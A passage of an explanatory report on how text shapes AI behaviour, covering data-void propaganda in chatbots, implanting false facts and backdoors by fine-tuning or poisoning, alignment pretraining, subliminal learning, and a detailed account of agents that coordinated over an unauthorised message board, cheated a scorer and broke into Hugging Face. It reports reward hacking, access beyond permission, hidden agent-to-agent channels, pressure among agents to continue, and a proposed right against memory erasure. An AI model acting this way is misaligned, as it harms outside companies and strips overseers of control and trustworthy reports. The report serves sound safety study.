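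The researchers attribute most of the citations to data voids, which are topics that reputable sources have barely covered, so a search returns whatever has been published. Five of their questions came from NewsGuard, five matched obscure stories on Pravda sites, and three concerned famous claims that the press had widely debunked. The NewsGuard questions produced 14 of the 34 citations, the questions about obscure stories produced 20, and the questions about famous claims produced none.

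They also criticise NewsGuard's method. The company did not publish its full set of questions or its rules for classifying answers, and it chose obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. It also counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. But their own sample is small, because 32 answers to the same question provide much less evidence than answers to 32 different questions would.

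The researchers argue that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations across all kinds of questions, but this is not obvious. A propagandist has the best chance of being cited on a topic nobody else has written about, and can create one by inventing a scandal. The data void would then explain why the chatbot found a page that was put there for grooming. The researchers acknowledge that people may create voids on purpose. Their results are stronger evidence against the idea that the network had changed the models' weights, since a model that had learned the Kremlin's outlook in training should show it on well-known topics too.

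Newer models still have the problem. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. The topics were chosen because they lacked mainstream coverage. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a sanctioned Russian outlet. About one in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without naming the source, and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

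The rates range from 5% to 71% largely because the researchers asked different questions. To find out how often ordinary users see such claims, we would need to know how often they ask about topics in a void. If one question in 200 is about such a topic, and chatbots repeat a false claim in 70% of those cases, then 0.35% of all answers repeat a false claim about a topic in a void.

The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give 500,000 or more Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine per month in the European Union. The estimate multiplies four figures: the number of people who use chatbots for news, the share of that use that concerns Ukraine, the number of answers involved, and the share of those answers that show Russian influence. If all four were twice their true values, the total would be 16 times too high. The group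 also used Google searches to estimate interest in Ukraine, but people may ask chatbots about different things than they search for.

Russian planners seem interested in training data as well as search. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* describes leaked documents, reported by Bloomberg, that include a sanctioned firm's plans for reference websites that AI developers would collect for training. One operation aimed at Germany called for more than 200,000 web pages. The documents are evidence of what the firm wanted to do, but they don't establish that any model changed as a result.

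### An encyclopedia written by a model

Grokipedia is a better test of machine-written text. xAI launched it in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, and a language model drafts and maintains its entries (DiResta and Robertson, 2026, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*). Other companies' chatbots soon began to cite it.

The largest count comes from Ahrefs, which sells data on search engines. In *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, Law, the company's director of content marketing, reports 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in its database of AI answers, compared with 24.9 million for Wikipedia. Most of Grokipedia's citations came from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had 70 times as many citations but about 1,600 times as many visits from search engines, so Grokipedia is much more prominent in chatbots' answers than its human readership would suggest. Still,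 the marketing firm Profound put Grokipedia's share of ChatGPT's daily citations at only 0.01% to 0.02%, according to Storyboard18.

A chatbot that cites Grokipedia may often give the answer it would have given from Wikipedia, so a citation doesn't mean that Grokipedia changed the answer. Law compared 10,000 pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia pages on the same subjects, using a measure of similarity in meaning on which identical texts score 1. The pairs averaged 0.79, against about 0.62 for mismatched pages. But two pages can score highly and still disagree about the one fact a user wants.

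Grokipedia cites some sources that Wikipedia avoids. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* cites a Cornell Tech analysis that found 2.6 million Grokipedia citations, 6% of the total, to sources that Wikipedia's editors rate as poor, including 42 to Stormfront, a white nationalist forum.

In tests by The Guardian, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions. It did not cite Grokipedia when asked to repeat well-known falsehoods, such as those about the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, but it did on more obscure subjects. There it repeated a debunked claim about the historian Richard Evans and his work as an expert witness, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source multiple times*. The Pravda network shows the same pattern, though xAI presumably did not intend to mislead ChatGPT.

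Mistakes in Grokipedia may now last a long time. As of early August 2026, none of its six million articles had changed since 24 April, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*. Two automated accounts had made 57.8% of the edit requests in DiResta and Robertson's data, but they stopped between March and mid-April, PPC Land reports. Readers kept sending suggestions, but nobody processed them. Any chatbot that searches the site keeps finding the same errors, and a developer that collects its articles for training will collect the errors too.

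### Training a model on a false claim

Experiments with synthetic document fine-tuning are the clearest evidence that machine-written text can change what a model treats as true. Slocum and colleagues used the technique to try to make Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, accept false claims. For each claim, they had a language model describe in detail a world where the claim was true, then write 40,000 varied documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook chapters. They trained Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

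The study tested 24 claims of varying plausibility. Some concerned events after the end of Llama's training data, so nothing in that data contradicted them. Others were invented events from before that date, or technical errors that sounded right. The least plausible claims contradicted basic science. One was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it weakens with the square.

The trained models used most of the claims in tasks that never mentioned them. For example, the researchers taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Belief fell only slightly when the researchers told models that their recent training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles. When Claude Sonnet 4 argued against a claim for four turns, the trained models often tried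 to persuade Claude that the claim was true.

Models used claims from the system prompt in tasks but often gave them up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to make models keep such claims by training them to treat facts stated in the prompt as true. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the trained models still gave up the claims in long arguments. Models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact gave it up less readily.

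Training was least effective at implanting the obviously false claims. The model that had learned the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about invented events before then.

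A tract that reaches the training data could therefore have a deeper effect than one that an agent only reads. But Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts, and they acknowledge that implanting values or a whole system of beliefs may be different. Also, half of the documents in their extra training supported the claim, a far larger share than anyone could achieve by publishing on the web.

### Whether stories about bad AI make AI bad

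Sceptics attribute much of what appeared on Moltbook to stories about rebellious machines in the models' training data. Training on such writing might also make a model less aligned when it works as an assistant, an effect researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training four models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than a leading model, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on web text without documents that mentioned AI or sinister non-human minds. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

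The models then answered 4,174 two-option questions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any training as an assistant.

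| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about misbehaving AI had a small effect, which disappeared on questions they did not cover. Since each question has two options, a model that guessed would choose the misaligned one half the time. A rise from 45% to 51% could therefore mean that the model had become less certain rather than more inclined to misbehave. Each version took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, so the researchers trained each only once and can't say how much the results would vary by chance.

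The low scores are harder to explain away, because guessing would almost never produce 9% and the effect of the good examples carried over to questions without matching documents. Removing AI discussion also helped, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. But the filter removed 9.3% of the web text, including a lot of harmless material, so the filtered model may have chosen differently partly because it knew less about AI.

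Tice and colleagues then tested whether these tendencies survived training as an assistant. They trained all four models on the same examples of good replies, then on pairs of better and worse replies. When given a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model originally trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI.

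The model trained on text about misbehaving AI unexpectedly ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may correct a bad habit more easily if the model has already been trained on many clear examples of it. They got a lasting increase in misalignment only in some versions given the bad examples late in training, and someone who publishes a tract can't control when a developer's model is trained on it.

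All these questions ask a small model to choose between two described actions. The models could not work as agents, so the experiment can't show whether a model that chooses the misaligned action in a question would also take it when given real tools. Leading developers also train their models much more extensively after the first stage, which might remove more of the effect or, if Tice and colleagues are right about the bad examples, change it in unexpected ways.

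### Traits that the text never mentions

Models can also pick up traits from text in which a reader would find no sign of them. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student also came to prefer owls. When the teacher was misaligned, some students gave harmful suggestions, according to Knutsson's *AI models can secretly infect each other* (2025).

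The effect seems to occur only between closely related models. GPT models passed traits to other GPT models, and Qwen models to other Qwen models, but traits did not pass between the two families. A likely explanation is that when the teacher and student start from nearly the same weights, training on the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, which can transfer the trait. The same output would move a student with different starting weights in another direction.

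This makes the effect a poor way to spread an aim through the open web, where developers collect text from people and many unrelated models. It matters more inside a company that trains one model on the output of another from the same family. Reading the text before training would not be enough protection there, because a person would see only numbers.

### Ten thousand books in fifteen trillion tokens

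Suppose someone publishes 10,000 machine-written books in favour of one doctrine. At 133,000 tokens each, they come to

10,000 × 133,000 = 1.33 billion tokens.

A developer that trains on 15 trillion tokens and collects every one of the books gets

1.33 billion / 15 trillion ≈ 0.009%

of its training text from them. At the prices worked out earlier, the books would cost between $13,000 and $430,000. To reach the 1% that Tice and colleagues used, the publisher would need about 1.1 million books, at a cost of roughly $1.5 million to $48 million. A government could afford that. It would still have to get the books past developers' filters, which usually remove duplicates and text of low quality.

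Grokipedia shows that such volumes are possible. Its pages average 3,942 words in Law's sample. If that average holds for all six million articles, the encyclopedia contains about 31 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the same 15 trillion. But it covers every subject, so only a small part of it could promote any one doctrine.

The number of documents may also matter more than their share of the whole corpus. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents could plant a behaviour in a model, regardless of the model's size or the amount of clean text around them. Volný describes this as the number needed to get information into a model, which makes the result sound broader than it is. The documents trained models to produce nonsense after a particular phrase, and the models otherwise behaved normally.

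A trigger of that kind has no competition. Suppose, very crudely, that a model's response to a subject depends on the share of relevant documents that support a claim. With n documents for it and m against, the share is

n / (n + m).

If the trigger phrase appears nowhere else, m is zero and the share is 100%, whether the corpus has one trillion or fifteen trillion tokens. For the claim that AI systems should rule over people, m is already very large and grows with the corpus, so 250 documents make up a smaller and smaller share. Slocum and colleagues found results consistent with this, since the claims that were easiest to implant were about events that no other training text described. They also cite earlier work suggesting that when training texts conflict, what a model learns depends on how often a claim appears or how trustworthy its sources look.

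An obscure doctrine falls somewhere between these cases. Few people have written about whether an AI system's saved notes deserve protection, so 10,000 books on the subject might make up most of what a model reads about it. The model would probably learn what the doctrine says but wouldn't necessarily accept it, just as a model can read a lot about astrology without using it to make decisions. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, five billion tokens about misbehaving AI, or about 38,000 books' worth, did not affect the model's choices on questions without matching documents.

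Researchers could test this directly by adding the same set of tracts to training corpora of increasing size, then checking what the resulting models know about the doctrine and whether they act on it in unrelated tasks. Tice and colleagues list a version of this as an open question, asking whether a fixed amount of text is enough to influence a model's tendencies or the amount has to grow with the model.

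### Removing text and adding text

For the search route, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* recommends supporting reliable reporting on neglected topics and warning users when a search finds few good sources. GDI suggests keeping a regularly updated list of sites linked to hostile states and excluding those sites from chatbots' searches. On a topic in a data void, this might leave the chatbot with no sources. That would be an improvement only if the chatbot then said it had found no reliable source instead of making up an answer.

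Tice and colleagues tested two changes to the training data in the same experiment. Removing discussion of AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on questions with matching documents and by 18 points on the others. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it by 36 and 34 points, respectively. Doing both worked about as well as adding the documents alone.

Tice and colleagues attribute the difference to the content of the added documents. Many of them describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and decides against it, whereas the filtered model's training data contains very little about such choices. This is a reason not to remove every manifesto for AI dominance from the training data, provided the data also includes good replies to them. Tice and colleagues still favour filtering some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor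 a model's reasoning, which could help a model learn when it is being watched.

Developers can use the second remedy without retraining a model from scratch. In one version, Tice and colleagues took a model that had finished its first stages of training and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them about well-behaved AI. After being trained as an assistant, the model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that was given ten times as many such documents throughout its training.

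Models trained on the added documents scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability. The model trained on them throughout scored 74% on a test of easy science questions, down from 85%, while those trained on them only near the end scored 83%. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Models trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, sometimes start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Tice and colleagues tested whether earlier training on text about well-behaved AI would prevent this, and it did not.

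## Whether agents that share a story act on it together

Agents that pick up the same belief through files, messages or training may still act on it separately. If ten agents at the software firm have read the essay about saved notes, each might leave the notes in place when told to delete them, but they aren't coordinating if none of them takes the others into account. Agents coordinate when each one's actions depend on what it expects the others to do. The ten would be coordinating if one hid copies in a particular folder because it expected the others to look there, and the others looked there because they expected to find copies.

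Many joint projects fail unless enough agents join. Let b be the benefit of success, judged by the agent's own aims, c the cost of joining a project that fails, and p the probability that enough others join. Joining is worthwhile if

p·b > (1 − p)·c, or p > c / (b + c).

If a failure is three times as bad as a success is good, an agent should join only if p is above 75%. An agent that keeps the notes only because it thinks deleting them is wrong will keep them whatever p is. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by telling some agents that nobody else has read the essay and seeing whether they behave differently.

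A shared text can make agents more likely to act together by giving them the same goal, a name for their group and a role for each. The chance rises further if the agents know that the others have read the text too. On a message board, an agent can see the replies and expect others to have seen its own. An agent that got an idea from its training data has to guess who else holds it, though copies of one model may guess well, because each can consider what it would do in the other's place.

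### Settling on a name

Agents can coordinate without any story. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in Science Advances in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five games, but the prompt never mentioned a larger group.

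Every group ended up using a single letter. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3 agreed within about 15 rounds, while groups running on the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing among 26 letters also reached agreement. The whole group came to agree because each agent was trying to match its next partner, though none was aiming for group-wide agreement.

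The groups also developed preferences that the researchers could not have found by testing one agent. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, indistinguishable from chance. By their third game, they chose it 56.3% of the time. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 85% of cases, but an agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q next in only 45%. Small differences like this built up over many games, so groups settled on M more often than Q.

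Ashery and colleagues then tested how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn a settled convention. They started with groups that all used one letter and added agents that always played the other. In one case with Llama 3, about one agent out of 48 (2%) was enough. In another with Llama 2, it took 67% of the group. One group of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any stubborn agents. Similar experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%.

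These results probably overstate how easily a few agents could spread an ideology. No agent had a reason to care which letter the group settled on, and it earned points for giving in. An agent asked to drop its task, or to help one country dominate the world, has much more at stake. Each group also ran on a single model, and all four models are now old. Still, the experiment shows that a safety test on one agent can miss a tendency that appears only when many agents interact.

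### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large number of agents at OpenAI coordinated without being asked to. The company was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each task names a software flaw that the agent has to use to obtain a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated. Some of them found a place where they could leave one another messages, and hundreds went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

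METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened between 8 and 13 July. Two staff from METR, which tests leading AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

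The agents shared a false belief about how OpenAI would score them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved. Many were impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents soon found other ways to get the right flags. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and warned the others that the scorer would reject any flag obtained without using the named flaw. OpenAI's own scorer didn't check this, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the flags they had.

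Much of the group's work followed from this belief. Agents set out to deceive the scorer or learn how it worked, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for information about it. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, since they expected the scorer to find the evidence in its records. The label also affected which agents took risks. Some agents looked for others with little budget left and tried to recruit them for experiments that might ruin the recruits' own tasks. One agent that had promised to take part tried to delay its experiment by two hours. Another replied that the reluctant agent was poisoned and had no score to lose, while the result "saves hundreds". The reluctant agent then decided to keep its promise, though METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

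Some of these experiments made no sense for an agent working alone. OpenAI shut an agent down once it submitted its answer, so the agent could never learn how the scorer treated it. But it could set up a script that would report to the agents still running. Several agents did this, and one described it as altruistic. The agent that first proposed the idea eventually deleted its own script because it thought the script too likely to spoil its score.

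### How ideas, roles and excuses spread

METR could trace some ideas from one agent to another. On 9 July, an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently independently. Several hours after that, a third mailbox appeared, and within about seven minutes another agent had inspected it and decided to copy the practice. By 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes. Agents therefore took up the practice both because they were alike and because they read one another's messages.

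The agents also assigned each other roles. One agent took over the notes of another that had the same task and less budget left, then handed out hundreds of jobs. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. An agent in charge of a shared file was called its "owner", and others could post "HOLD" or "VETO" to stop an action. When one owner went silent, a teammate looked up how long others had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown and took over only after nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. The takeover meets the definition of coordination because the teammate waited to see what the others would do.

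Coordination often broke down as well. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. Another complained that its colleagues had ignored its requests to pause. Agents also passed on bad predictions. One became convinced that many of their virtual computers would restart at a certain time and persuaded others to hurry, but none did.

The most worrying idea to spread was a justification for continuing. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but one of them then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In another case OpenAI described, an agent paused because it recognised that it shouldn't harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI lists four causes of the incident: cheating for higher scores, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and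 agents adopting one another's goals.

Agents also sometimes restrained each other. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and first asked the others for consent. One of them vetoed the email because it would have manipulated a real person, and the first agent complied. Another agent recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. But such cases were rare, and over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in.

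### A shared task or a shared ideology

METR had AI systems read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared credentials or infrastructure | 66 |
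| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The agents' shared task explains most of this. They faced similar obstacles, believed the same thing about the scorer and thought a general way to cheat would help them all. Nearly all of their reasons were about passing the test, and none were about who should hold power or how AI systems should treat people.

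The task doesn't fully explain why agents gave up their own chances in order to help others, or why METR saw no sign of free-riding. In OpenAI's account, agents described themselves as a "swarm" or "collective", and some stopped considering whether their work would help with their own task. This resembles loyalty to a group, but it may come from training. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together. According to its technical report, the research model was trained while agents were already using an earlier unauthorised message board, whose importance OpenAI had not yet understood. The copies might therefore have been inclined to help one another before they read any messages in July.

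The timing suggests that the messages also mattered. After one agent showed that the attack worked, participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% within hours. But an agent in a separate training run had searched Hugging Face for a missing file as early as May, so the idea of looking there didn't have to come from another agent. METR studied only agents that had used the board. To measure the board's effect, investigators would need to compare them with agents that had the same tasks and budgets but never found it, and count how many of those attacked outside systems on their own.

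The table also relies on automated judgements that the investigators had no time to check carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol did the analysis, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying and may have made them look more coordinated than they were. OpenAI also limited how many passages of the agents' reasoning METR could quote. But the investigators did check messages against the records of the agents that sent them, so the evidence that the agents worked together is much stronger than the evidence about their motives.

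### Purges and mutual protection

The agents at OpenAI shared a task but no obvious doctrine. Papadopoulos and colleagues planted a doctrine in their team of coding agents, and some then wrote about their colleagues the way people write about political opponents. In a trial involving German dominance, the prompt made the first agent a "Warden of the Iron Foundation" and told it that anyone still asking about their assignment had misunderstood. A memory file from that trial lists four files and two agents as "purged and aligned with the Mandate". Agents that adopted a doctrine of AI dominance recorded that they belonged to a "sovereign network".

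These notes show that agents took up a group name and a role along with the ideology. They are weaker evidence that any agent acted against another. A "purge" may have been only a message that received a favourable reply, and the violent wording fits the character described in the prompt. The agents' files would be better evidence, because an observer can compare them before and after a reported purge.

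The whale trial gives a clearer example of cooperation. The first agent proposed a joint "listening map" and gave a colleague part of the job, including finding out where underwater microphones already existed. That colleague had started with no interest in whales but began messaging others about the project. The group recorded the project in its memory files, and each agent's share made sense only if others did theirs. To find out how much the messages contributed to the disruption, the researchers could give six agents the same doctrine and stop them from communicating. If just as many abandoned their tasks, the doctrine alone would explain the disruption.

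Agents that believe AI systems deserve moral concern might also try to protect each other from deletion or shutdown. In the AI welfare trials, an agent running on GPT-5.4 suggested a right to protection against arbitrary memory erasure. One running on Claude Haiku 4.5 said it had added a log of discontinued agents "to mark that they existed", not to save them.

The Hugging Face incident offers little support for the idea that agents generally try to keep one another running. Agents there pressed their peers to take risks that could end their runs, and one authorised an experiment only if the volunteer would accept "permadeath". None of the agents reported each other to people, and METR found only three to six that even considered it. But their stated reasons were mostly that reporting was not their job or that they saw no way to do it, which suggests indifference more than solidarity.

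An experiment on whether AI agents protect each other has to separate several motives. Researchers could ask an agent to shut down a model it has worked with, a model it has never worked with, or an ordinary program doing equally useful work. If the agent resists equally in all three cases, it may only object to losing the work. Researchers should also vary whether the agent still needs the other model to finish its own task, because an agent could keep a useful model running without valuing its survival. Even then, the agent might be acting out a familiar story about machines that defend each other. The most informative trials would present the shutdown as routine maintenance, never mention loyalty, and check whether the agent actually blocked the shutdown.

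### Swarms that people direct

A person can also make many agents act together by giving them all instructions. The operator chooses the goal, assigns the roles and sets the schedule, so no agent has to persuade another or believe the message it posts. If one person ran the four Moltbook accounts that commented within seconds of each other, as Li suspects, they were a small group of this kind. An outside observer would see the same slogans and timing as in a group that had organised itself.

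The experiment by Ashery and colleagues suggests how a directed swarm could influence agents that nobody controls. The researchers fixed the behaviour of the stubborn agents, and the others adapted to match them. In a network of 1,000 agents, the lowest and highest thresholds they found would be 20 and 670 stubborn agents. The comparison is crude, since agents on a social network can ignore a post without losing points. But creating more agents costs an operator very little, so a high threshold is less of an obstacle than it would be for a person recruiting human supporters.

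Directed swarms pose a different problem for defenders because investigators can look for the person responsible, and the swarm may stop when that person does. OpenAI says that no human directed the dangerous actions in July, though people had chosen the tasks, turned off some safeguards and run thousands of agents at once. That activity died down after a large batch of agents suddenly stopped running on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. In its technical report, OpenAI also warns that attackers may start using collectives of autonomous agents. A person could then start an operation and leave the agents to organise the rest.

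### The surroundings that agents share

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues that developers can't make groups of AI agents safe by working on one model at a time. The essay imagines 100 fishing boats whose crews hear a warning about whales. Ninety boats turn back, and the ten that carry on return with a catch. If nobody penalises those ten, fewer boats will turn back next time. Well-behaved agents could likewise lose out to agents with fewer scruples, because AI agents have no equivalent of the laws and reputations that restrain people.

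The essay uses "unruly swarms" for populations whose behaviour can't be predicted from the alignment of each agent. It gives two reasons to expect them: aligned agents may not be aligned as a group, and no real environment will contain only aligned agents. Bariach therefore wants as much investment in the conditions and incentives that govern how agents interact as in the agents themselves.

The naming game supports the first reason, since groups developed preferences that single agents didn't show. The Hugging Face incident supports it only partly, because the research model's faults were visible in individual agents. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing its systems had become more common during one of the model's training runs. The incident also differs from the story of the boats in that nearly all the agents ran on the same model and they cooperated rather than competed.

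The agents' surroundings still had a large effect on their behavior in July. The agents had tasks they could not solve, no safe way to give up and a channel in which cheating looked normal. One agent that noticed a serious leak of credentials considered telling someone, then reasoned, "We can notify? No user." A developer could change some of these conditions without retraining the model, for example by letting agents declare a task impossible without lowering their score and giving them an address for reporting other agents. Agents would also have to use these options, and the ones in July rarely looked for any.
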